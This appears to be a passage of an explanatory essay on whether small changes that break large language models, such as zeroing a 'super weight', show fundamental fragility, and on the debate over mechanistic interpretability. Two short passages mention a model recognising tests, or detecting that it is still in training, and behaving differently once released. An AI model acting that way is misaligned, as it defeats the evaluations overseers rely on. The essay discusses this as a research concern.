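# Do small changes that break large AI models show that the models are fundamentally fragile?

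## What do complex system, small change and fragility mean here?

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the language model Llama-7B could write only gibberish after just one of the roughly seven billion numbers that determine how it works was set to zero. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) reports that language models kept 72–95% of their accuracy at predicting text when whole layers were deleted or neighbouring ones swapped.

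A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues, and the large ones can answer questions and write code. The two results raise the question of whether such models are fragile by nature or one experiment changed a part that matters and the other did not. The answer depends a good deal on what "complex", "small" and "fragile" mean, and people often use all three loosely.

### How a language model works

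A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. It generates text by picking a token according to those probabilities, appending it and predicting again. Most large models use a design from 2017 called the transformer.

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (512 of them in the original design, thousands in current models). The vector then passes through a stack of layers, from about a dozen in small models to around a hundred in large ones. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feedforward part, or MLP, which works on each vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Both add to it, and as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, this is why researchers call the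 running vector the residual stream. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the step from layer ℓ to the next in one line, here without its token positions:

rₗ₊₁ = rₗ + Attnₗ(rₗ) + MLPₗ(rₗ)

The line is a simplification, because in a real model the feedforward part usually reads the vector after attention has added to it, and both parts rescale the vector before reading it. But the layers do add to the vector, so the vector that leaves the last layer is the starting vector plus everything that every layer wrote. Deleting one layer removes its contribution from that sum and changes what later layers read, but most of the sum remains. Similarly, a very large number that an early layer writes stays in the stream until something cancels it. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found such a case in Qwen3-4B, where a single layer enlarges the first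 token's vector several hundredfold and later layers pass the result along almost unchanged.

A large AI model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, also called parameters, which then stay the same for every input. The model computes activations as it processes a particular input. Its basic operation is to multiply incoming activations by weights and add up the products, with nonlinear functions between these operations. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, puts the size of current models at anywhere from under a billion parameters to many trillions.

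No person chooses the value of any weight. Training normally starts from random values and shows the model a text, one token at a time. At each position it computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Backpropagation then calculates which direction of change in each weight would have lowered the loss, and training adjusts the weights slightly in that direction. Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, was trained this way on more than 15 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning is similar training on a smaller set of examples after the main run has ended. Prompting, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, changes the activations but not the weights.

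Researchers often study what a part of a model does by changing something on purpose and watching the result. Any such change, whether to weights, activations, training or input, is a perturbation. An ablation is a perturbation that disables a part by setting it to zero or replacing it with a neutral value.

### Perplexity

The usual score for the damage is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gave the n tokens of the text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each computed from the tokens before it, then

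perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64, its inverse is 64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average the model did as badly as someone picking evenly among four tokens. If damage to the model lowers only the last probability, from 1/8 to 1/8,000, perplexity rises to 40. One very bad guess in three multiplied the score by ten, so when a paper reports that perplexity rose a thousandfold, a minority of the guesses could account for the rise.

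A perfect model has a perplexity of 1, and a model that gives equal probability to all V tokens in its vocabulary has a perplexity of V. A damaged model can score worse than V if it puts high probability on wrong tokens. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently. This matters little in ablation experiments, which compare a model with a damaged copy of itself on the same text.

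However, a model can keep some of its abilities even when its perplexity rises sharply. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set a few critical weights in OLMo-7B to zero. Perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a four-choice question test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, where guessing would give about 25%. Ranking four given answers is evidently much easier than writing text, so anyone reporting a loss of function has to specify which function was lost.

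### Complex systems

*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) says that "complex system" has no standard definition, and places such systems somewhere between a mechanical clock, whose parts interact in simple and predictable ways, and rolling dice. A workable definition is a system of many parts whose nonlinear interactions produce behaviour that is hard to infer from the parts alone. Nonlinear means that effects are not proportional to causes, so doubling a change may not double its effect.

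*Measuring complexity* (Wiesner and Ladyman, 2019) lists five conditions that a complex system must meet: many elements, many interactions, disorder, feedback, and openness to its environment. The system must also show at least one product of those conditions: nonlinearity, self-organisation, robustness of order, robustness of function, nestedness, adaptive behaviour, modularity or memory.

A trained model easily has enough parts to count as a complex system. It probably has the disorder too, since disorder here means some lack of correlation among the parts, and the weights start out random. Feedback and openness are harder to judge. Within a single prediction, information runs through the layers in one direction only. There is feedback when the model writes, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input, and during training, because each correction starts from weights set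 by earlier corrections. *Predictability of Complex Systems* describes complex systems as gradually collapsing once they are cut off from the outside world, but a model stored on a disk does not collapse. The label "complex system" therefore fits a model in training or in use better than it fits the file of weights, although most ablation experiments alter the file.

A trained model has several of the products of complexity on Wiesner and Ladyman's list: it is nonlinear, it adapts to examples in its prompt, and it tolerates the loss of some layers. The list includes robustness twice and does not include fragility, so the claim that a complex system is fragile does not follow from the definition and needs evidence.

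Calling a model complex does bear on the puzzle in one respect. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, count language models among the complex systems that adapt or learn, along with brains and economies, and contrast these with physical systems such as fluids. The molecules of a fluid are nearly identical, whereas adaptation adjusts each component of a learning system individually. Removing any one molecule from a glass of water makes no difference. There is no such guarantee for a model's weights, and it would be odd to expect all seven billion to matter equally.

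### Three measures of a small change

When someone says a tiny change broke a model, "tiny" can mean at least three things. The change may be small by count, meaning it alters few weights. It may be small in relative size, meaning the altered weights stay close to their old values. Or it may be small in activation change, meaning the numbers the model computes stay close to what they were.

These measures diverge because a weight multiplies an incoming activation. If the activation is x, changing the weight by Δw changes the sum it feeds by x × Δw. Zeroing a weight of 2 shifts the sum by 0.2 if x is 0.1 and by 1,000 if x is 500, so the weight alone isn't enough to determine the size of the shift.

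The Llama-7B result is the clearest example. The change was as small as possible by count, since it affected only one of about seven billion weights, and that weight was not the largest. But Yu and colleagues found that setting it to zero shrank one enormous activation, which otherwise persists through the rest of the model, by 75%. Perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. The relative size of the change depends on what it is compared with, because the weight lost 100% of its value while the full set of weights, taken together, barely changed.

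By contrast, an experiment in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) altered very many weights, replacing each with a statistical prediction of its value. Doing this in one layer raised perplexity by 16%, to 26.22. Doing it in nine or more layers drove perplexity past 100,000. This is less of a paradox than the paper suggests. The predictions were good, capturing on average about 91% of the variation in the best-predicted type of weight. But the remaining 9% means a typical error of about 30% of the weights' own spread (the square root of 0.09), which is hardly a small change to make to most of a layer.

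Unlike the other two measures, activation change is already partly an effect. If zeroing a weight removes most of a giant activation, the later layers receive a large disturbance, and their failure looks much less disproportionate. "Small cause, huge effect" therefore describes the step from the weight to the activation better than it describes the model's response to the changed activation. The result is still important because people store, copy, round and edit weights, so the size of a change to the weights is often what matters to them.

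### From a large effect to fundamental fragility

A response is brittle if a change that is small by some stated measure causes a large loss of function. This is an observation about one change to one model. A system is fragile if it tends to fail under the changes that are likely to occur in use. Fundamental fragility is a stronger claim, that this tendency follows from being a large trained system and that no change of design or training would remove it. Much of the disagreement about these experiments comes from inferring a stronger claim from a weaker one.

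Whether a brittle response makes a model fragile depends partly on how often the damaging change occurs. A rough measure of fragility is the harm from each possible change multiplied by its probability, added up over all the changes. Yu and colleagues list a single critical weight for Llama-7B. If a memory fault wiped out one weight at random, the chance of hitting that one would be about one in seven billion. The chance would be higher if an attacker chose the weight. Rounding, which engineers use to shrink models, can change every weight at once, including the critical one. The same laboratory result can therefore matter little or be a practical problem, depending on who or what changes the weights.

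A weakness can also be more or less fundamental. It may be specific to one model, and retraining might remove it. It may be common to an architecture, and a different design might avoid it. Or it may affect all large trained systems, and only then is it fundamental in the full sense. In image-recognition networks, whether a trained network survives the deletion of a layer can depend on its design. Networks with residual connections tolerate the deletion, while comparable networks without them do not, according to 2016 work by Veit and colleagues that *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) cites.

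The evidence on critical single weights is above the lowest grade but below the highest. Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the collapse in five models, from several developers, by zeroing weights at known critical positions. They saw no effect in five other models and concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. That may be right, but their test does not establish it, because they picked the weights in those five models by size alone. The critical weight in Llama-7B was not the largest, so they may have zeroed the wrong ones. The models that did collapse are all transformers, so they provide no direct evidence about other designs.

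Design may also matter within the transformer family. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano (2025) tracked the growth of giant activations during the training of the Pythia models, a family of open models in several sizes. The growth fitted a regular mathematical curve whose shape depended on the model's design, which suggests that developers could predict it, and perhaps control it, before training begins. To show that the weakness is optional, however, someone would still have to build a capable model without it.

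### Three senses of understanding

Claims that these models are fragile often come with a claim that nobody understands them, which also has more than one meaning. Understanding a model can mean knowing how it was trained. Outsiders know nearly all of this for open models, but Jurafsky and Martin note that they do not know the details for commercial ones. Understanding a model can also mean knowing what its individual weights do, which cannot be learned from the training method alone. Researchers had to examine the trained Llama-7B to find which weight was critical.

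Researchers have succeeded in explaining some particular behaviours. Jurafsky and Martin describe work by Manning and colleagues on attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of a layer. Some heads link a verb's direct object to the verb. In "it goes on to plug a few diversified mutual funds", such a head connects "funds" with "plug". This explains one specific part of how the model handles grammar, but leaves nearly everything else about the model unexplained.

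In the most demanding sense, understanding a model means having a usable account of the whole. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of fluid dynamics, which predicts how water flows from a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, without tracking any molecules. They treat this kind of compressed but predictive description as the minimum sign of emergence, but it is also a fair standard for understanding a model. With an account that met this standard, an engineer could predict how the model will respond to a change that nobody has tried yet.

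Without such an account, people learn about a model's weak spots mostly by testing for them, and cannot rule out the ones they have not tested for. But the lack of an account is not evidence that the model is fragile. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked.

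## How much of a large model do researchers understand?

*Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the people who build the largest AI models admit they cannot fully control them because they do not fully understand them. Few researchers would dispute that full understanding is out of reach, but they disagree about how much is missing. In October 2026, one researcher estimated that the great majority of neurons in a large language model have one identifiable function, while another estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

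### The mathematics is no secret

Some people think the mystery of large models is overstated, because the mathematics is fully known and anyone with the weights can follow every step. Henry (2026) makes a version of this argument in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, responding to a talk in which the physicist Barak Shoshany called AIs black boxes. Henry agrees that nobody fully understands them, but points out that anyone with the weights can read the model's internal state layer by layer. Only people who send text to a commercial model and get text back are unable to look inside.

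Henry is right about this, and the access is valuable because it allows experiments that nobody can do with a brain. For example, Yu and colleagues could set one weight in Llama-7B to zero, run the model again on the same text and compare the two runs number by number.

Knowing the arithmetic is far from knowing what a trained model will do. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training the knowledge about objects sits in millions of weights. The trained network is hard to understand even though the code is easy. Someone who knows only the arithmetic has to run the model to find out what each change does. At one test a second, removing each weight of Llama-7B in turn would take more than 200 years, and more than 20 quintillion pairs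 of weights would still remain to be tested.

### Is full understanding a fair demand?

Others reply that nobody fully understands much else either. Henry's example is *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Biologists have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s but still argue about what it does and why. In medicine, general anaesthetics are a harder case than aspirin, because doctors have used them since the 1840s and researchers still disagree about how they work.

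This is a good argument against forbidding the use of a model until people understand all of it, but it is less good as reassurance. Doctors trust anaesthetics because of trials and a long record with patients whose bodies work much like the next patient's. Developers replace their models every few months, so no model builds up such a long record. Henry and Shoshany agree that tests are also less informative about a model than about a drug if the model can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Where testing is weaker, people have to rely more on knowledge of the mechanism, although that knowledge need not be complete.

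The worm is an imperfect comparison. Its wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but it doesn't reliably show how strongly one cell acts on another or whether the effect is to excite or inhibit. Researchers know both for every connection in an open model. But a large model has over a million neurons, while the worm has 302.

### Cammarata's essay

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. Its natural starting point is the neuron, a unit in the feedforward part of a layer that combines the numbers in the incoming vector into a single activation. Ideally each neuron would respond to one recognisable thing, but early researchers found many that seemed to respond to several unrelated things, and called these neurons polysemantic. The most famous one, in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts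 of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons, only because they do not interfere with each other. If so, these groupings reveal almost nothing, and researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study the network. To do this, they usually train a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the activations as a larger set of "features" that they hope are cleaner.

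In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most of this was a mistake. Cammarata works at the interpretability startup Goodfire and had helped to build the case for superposition. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's report on the essay, he now thinks the car-and-cat neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If so, the neuron detects one feature, and it looked tangled because researchers described it by the objects in the pictures rather than by the shape.

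Cammarata also withdraws an example of his own. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a group of connected neurons in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published example of this form.

Cammarata's retraining experiments are stronger evidence than either reinterpretation. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with architectural improvements that others had since introduced to help deep networks learn. He found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had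 coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car, but they did not combine unrelated things in one neuron. So at least in this family of image networks, the neurons were hard to interpret largely because of a design that people could change.

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that about 90% of what he calls neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

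The industry received the essay enthusiastically. *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reports praise from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and attributes the excitement to the hope that people who can see how a model works could find out why it misbehaves and stop it. Academics and rival researchers were less enthusiastic. *Media Monitor* reports three responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

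Potts's word is close to Cammarata's own description of the essay as a working hypothesis. But the word seems unfair to the InceptionV1 work, which anyone can repeat.

### Ninety per cent of what?

These percentages are hard to compare because they measure different things. The 1.7% is a share of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Researchers used a stronger language model to describe each neuron, then scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations.

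In current models a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata treats each sign as a separate pole. The 90% figure is the share of poles that have one job, so a neuron can have one job when positive and another when negative, and both poles still count as clean. The figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this growth recursive generalization and treats it as one job. That is reasonable, because each step follows from the one before, but a stricter judge could count two. He says the exact number depends on such thresholds and that nobody should rely on it too heavily. The rise from 1.7% to 90% therefore reflects a more lenient measure as well as newer models and better tools.

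Hilton's figure covers a model's inner workings as a whole, and *Media Monitor* gives no unit or method for it. One way to get such a small number is to replace part of a model with an explanation of that part and measure how well the model still works. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, did this with sparse autoencoders. He estimated that inserting one of the best then available at a single layer usually made a language model predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The last small gains in prediction take most of the training, so an explanation can reproduce most of a model's accuracy and still score very low on this scale. Hilton may have meant something else, but a figure like his need not be rhetorical.

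Both estimates can be true because researchers could know what each neuron does without knowing how the neurons together produce the model's behavior. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token for its predictions to stay almost unchanged. For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the number was about 286,000. Even if every one had a perfect label, researchers would still have to work out how they act together, and 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs. Most pairs presumably don't matter, but nobody can tell from the labels which ones do. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata accepts this as an open question.

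A count of neurons also leaves out the attention parts of the model and the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about neurons but expects something like superposition in the residual stream. She argues that the need for compression is much greater there, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, the neurons are easier to understand than the residual stream.

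### Google DeepMind's narrower aim

Ten months before the essay, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, one of the field's leading groups, no longer had complete explanations as its main goal. Over the previous year, the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what they call pragmatic interpretability. It now works on problems that directly stand in the way of advanced AI going well, chooses those where its skills give it an advantage over other researchers, and judges its progress by empirical feedback.

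The older aim of understanding a model completely has a real weakness. A team that wants to detect when a model is lying can test its detector on new cases and count the errors, but a team that wants complete understanding has no comparable score. It can spend years on explanations that look convincing but turn out to be of little use. This had happened to some extent with sparse autoencoders. The DeepMind team had earlier published negative results from using them on practical tasks, and Bushnaq's estimate shows how much of a model the autoencoders could miss.

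Researchers who still aim to understand models fully can answer that sparse autoencoders were the wrong tool. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that only approximates the original, so its failures are not necessarily failures to understand the original. Cammarata proposes studying the neurons directly. He also found that sparse autoencoders mostly rediscovered existing neurons, according to Africa's summary of the essay in *David Africa's Shortform* (2026). Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* adds that researchers have already found interpretable circuits and other regular structure in language and image models, which would be surprising if there were nothing orderly to find.

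A better reply is that the narrower aim misses weaknesses nobody thought to look for. A lie detector finds only lies, and critical weights were one such unforeseen weakness until someone discovered them by accident. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes the field's original purpose as turning a model's computations into something like readable source code, so that researchers could anticipate problems, including those of models that do not exist yet.

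The DeepMind team judged that other work would produce useful results sooner, but it did not show that complete explanation is impossible. Nanda's unenthusiastic response to the essay suggests that he has not changed his mind. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further and consider the whole mechanistic programme misguided. Whether the team or its critics are right depends mostly on whether explanations of a model's parts can be combined to predict how the whole model behaves, and in late 2025 there was little evidence either way.

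### What researchers can explain in a current model

On November 10, 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published some evidence on the parts of a large model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning the feedforward part of each layer consists of many separate blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

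In their first experiment, an ablation, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts for each token and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss had started at 2, that would raise perplexity by about 6%, from 7.4 to 7.8. The ablation changed the computation far less than the number of removed neurons suggests, because their activations were the weakest.

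They then traced what makes each neuron fire and which later neurons use its output, and grouped the results into distinct roles, or "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron is mainly for Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each neuron. Given only the description, a second model could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text rarely involves the neuron's topic. A harder test disabled the neuron and replaced its strong activations, token by token, with values guessed from the description. The guessed values repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could in principle repair.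 The agents could also write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These results are a considerable advance on 2023. A researcher can now pick a neuron in a capable modern model, get a sentence about what it does, and use that sentence to predict roughly what the neuron will do next and how much removing it would harm the model's performance. But the 73% applies to one neuron at a time. If predictions replaced thousands of neurons at once, the errors could cancel out or accumulate, and researchers can't tell which from the single-neuron score.

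The sparsity result also looks less impressive on closer inspection. inneratom-ai notes that Tigges and colleagues left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. When that expert's neurons are included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. A better way of choosing which neurons to keep lowers the share to 12% for the same loss. Across 23 open models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. As models grow, each neuron may become easier to describe while the explanation of any one prediction gets longer.

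In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts the tokens before the neurons process them. Nobody had yet run that check on the model Goodfire used, and at the end of November inneratom-ai had not yet run its own planned test of the 90% figure. Cammarata reports similar results for open models with trillions of parameters. testingthewaters points out that outsiders do not know whether the techniques apply to the leading commercial models, whose architectures are not public, though some of the work probably carries over.

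## Are there limits that better methods could not remove?

Much of what researchers could not explain in November 2026 might only need more work. Some people think part of it can never be explained, and they give at least five different reasons. This matters for fragility because, if no usable account of a whole model is possible, people will have to keep testing models to find their weak spots, however good interpretability becomes.

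### Compression

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that any explanation short enough for a person to work with has to leave out the rare cases, which are often where the risks are. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can work with an explanation of perhaps a kilobyte, or about a paragraph.

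Paragraph-length explanations cannot distinguish all possible large models, because there are far more possible models than paragraphs. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are at most 2^8,000 different one-kilobyte texts, but there are 2^8,000,000,000,000 different one-terabyte files. More generally, an explanation that gives the right output for every input is a complete description of what the model does, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest such description. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) cites a similar result, a "Complexity Gap Theorem" that any explanation much simpler than the model must fail on some inputs.

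However, the shortest complete description may be far shorter than the file. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess only by playing against itself. Its training code and random seed would fit in a small file, and in principle they determine every weight. But as Lillicrap and Kording's example showed, simple code can produce a network that is hard to understand, so a description can be short and complete but useless for prediction.

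The whole explanation does not have to fit in one person's head, and the assumption that it must is the weakest premise. Nobody holds all of an airliner or an operating system in mind. Engineers look up the part they need, so the full explanation can be enormous as long as each answer is short. Rare cases are also not always hard to describe. The critical weight in Llama-7B was hard to find, and a summary of how typical weights behave would have left it out, but its location can be written in one line.

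A complete account of a large model probably could not fit in a paragraph, but a very long account with short answers is still possible.

Cheng draws a much stronger conclusion, that the valuable capabilities of language models are exactly the ones nobody can explain. If someone could fully explain a model, some set of human-readable rules would describe its behaviour on every input. Cheng equates such a set with an expert system, the kind of program that dominated AI in the 1980s. Developers built these systems by interviewing experts and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. Because expert systems turned out much weaker than language models, Cheng concludes that no such set of rules can exist for a language model.

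The history shows only that the rule sets developers wrote by hand, from what experts could put into words, were weaker. The proof works only if every possible rule set is weaker, and the model is a counterexample. It consists of instructions to multiply, add and apply simple functions to stored numbers, and a person can read any one of them. If these count as human-readable rules, then a rule set as capable as the model exists. If they don't count because there are too many, then "human-readable" means "short", and the proof adds nothing to the argument from size. Cheng partly concedes this in writing that a thick enough manual could in theory describe any skill.

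The conclusion would not follow even if the proof worked. If no rule set covers everything a model can do, every rule set leaves something out, but not necessarily everything of value. Geoffrey Hinton made a more careful version of the point in a 2018 interview that Hendrycks and Hiscott quote. He said that if there were simple rules for deciding whether a picture contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem ages ago. That claim is plausible because it is limited to simple rules.

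### Decomposition

A longer explanation would not help if a model's parts make no sense separately. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that large models are complex systems, and that scientists rarely understand such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists, for example, do not forecast the weather by tracking molecules. If interactions produce most of a model's behaviour, labelling its neurons will not be enough to explain it.

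The usual reply is that studying parts does not mean ignoring their interactions. Epidemiologists divide a population into people who can catch a disease (S), people who have it (I) and people who have recovered. In the simplest model the number of infected people changes at the rate

dI/dt = βSI − γI

where β measures how easily the disease spreads and γ how fast people recover. The product SI makes the system nonlinear, since doubling both groups quadruples the new infections. But the equation is still an account of parts and how they affect each other, and a computer can step it forward to get the course of an epidemic. The approach fails when there are too many important interactions to write down.

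Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, described in 1962 when studying a system one part at a time should work. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. His example was a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions within them. The temperature evens out quickly inside each room and slowly between rooms. Over a few minutes, someone can study one room and ignore the rest. Over a day, the other rooms matter, but only through their average temperatures.

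Weak connections between parts can still add up. Suppose a neuron receives 10,000 outside contributions of size 0.001. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1 (√10,000 × 0.001). If they all have the same sign, the total is 10. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe complex systems as having countless weak connections. These could be harmless or decisive, depending on whether they act together.

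It is not clear how nearly decomposable language models are. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often keep most of their behaviour when whole layers are removed, and infer that single components offer little insight. This evidence fits their argument badly, because if each layer depended on the exact output of all the others, removing one should ruin the rest. But every layer reads from and writes to the same residual stream, and the critical weight in Llama-7B affects nearly everything the model writes. Some parts of a model are probably nearly separate and others are not.

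Researchers can test whether two parts of a model contribute independently by disabling each part alone, then both together, and comparing the damage. If disabling both does about as much damage as the two separate amounts added together, the parts contribute almost independently on the texts tested.

Hendrycks and Hiscott favour a top-down approach called representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or suppress them, for example to make a model more honest. This may well be the right level for many purposes. But a description in terms of broad patterns also leaves out rare cases, so their objection to short explanations applies to it too.

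They also cite a poor track record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers set some of a model's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT appeared to have a clear role until researchers tried a different dataset. Months of work on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, produced an explanation of how it did one task, but the explanation held up less well when the task's format changed slightly. These failures are a good reason to distrust new explanations, but they are failures of particular methods, and researchers had better results with single neurons the following year.

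### Computational irreducibility

In 2022 Peter Park argued in *The limited upside of interpretability* that detailed knowledge of a model's insides may not help predict what it will do. An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in the distant future without simulating every day in between, but the quickest way to find out what a computationally irreducible system will do is to run it.

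Park takes the idea from ecologists, who give three reasons why ecosystems are unpredictable. Nobody can list in advance which features of an environment will matter, the interactions are very complex, and the system can create new situations. Park expects all three to hold for an advanced AI acting in the world. The cautionary example is the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from its neurons up, which fell far short of its aim.

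Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, replied that many important predictions are coarse. Nobody can predict AlphaZero's exact moves without running it, but someone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might find a computation inside a model that checks whether the model is still in training, and predict from this that the model will behave differently once released. Jenner called this example unrealistically optimistic but saw nothing in the argument to rule it out.

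Park agreed that researchers could find such facts if they were extremely lucky, but expected the work to go too slowly to be useful. That may be right, but it is a forecast about the pace of research, no longer a claim about a limit in principle. Another commenter objected that predictability comes in degrees. Chemists predict new cases fairly reliably and ecologists mostly don't, and it is hard to know in advance which group interpretability researchers will resemble.

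Present language models are certainly reducible in some respects. To save time, engineers often have a small model guess the next few tokens and a large model check them all at once. This works because the small model is often right. The tokens it gets wrong are presumably the ones for which the large model is most useful, so shortcuts may be hardest to find where people most want them. Park's argument is also more convincing for an agent that acts for days in a changing environment, where small early differences can grow, than for a single prediction.

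Experiments that damage a model are difficult because there are so many possible changes to test, but a rough calculation can replace many of the tests. Suppose that, in some part of a model, no incoming activation ever exceeds 10 in size and no weight exceeds 0.5. Then zeroing any single weight there shifts the sum it feeds by at most 5. This bound covers every weight in that part without testing any of them. The calculation does not show how a shift of 5 affects later layers, and such bounds usually get looser with each layer. But researchers could still use an unusually large bound to decide where to look for critical weights.

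### Non-identifiability

Several explanations may fit the same network equally well, in which case researchers cannot identify the right one. For example, the logic function XOR takes two inputs, A and B, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network could compute this as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods give the same outputs in all four cases, so researchers would have to look inside the network to tell which one it uses.

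Looking inside a network may not settle the question either. In one experiment, researchers trained very small networks on logic functions, including XOR, and checked every candidate explanation. They tried two strategies, and neither gave a unique answer. One was to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then work out what it computes. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. The other was to start from a candidate algorithm and look for a place in the network that carries it out. Several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match it in more than one place.

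If this also holds for large models, two competent teams could publish different explanations of the same behaviour, and both explanations could pass every test.

How much this matters depends on whether the rival accounts make different predictions. Imagine an output neuron that fires if it receives at least 1, and two neurons, P and Q, that each send it 1, so either is enough to make it fire. One team finds P, another finds Q, and each thinks it has found the cause. The first team should then expect the output neuron to stop firing when someone removes P, but it keeps firing. The disagreement here came from too few experiments, since removing P and Q separately and then together shows that either one is sufficient.

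Two accounts of a model might instead imply the same result for every possible experiment, including every intervention. An engineer can then use whichever is more convenient. Someone who wants to know what the model is "really" computing may find this unsatisfactory, but having two accounts does not make the model harder to predict or repair.

A problem arises when two explanations of a network predict the same result for every test that anyone has run, but different results for a test that nobody has run. Researchers can run every possible test on a network with two inputs, but not on a language model. It is unclear whether size makes the problem worse, because a larger network has more candidate explanations but also processes far more inputs that could distinguish them.

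### Computational hardness

Even if a good explanation exists, finding it could take too long. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of the search for circuits in multilayer perceptrons, the kind of network that forms the feedforward part of a transformer, are NP-hard. Roughly, if a method could solve every case of such a problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, P would equal NP, which most experts doubt.

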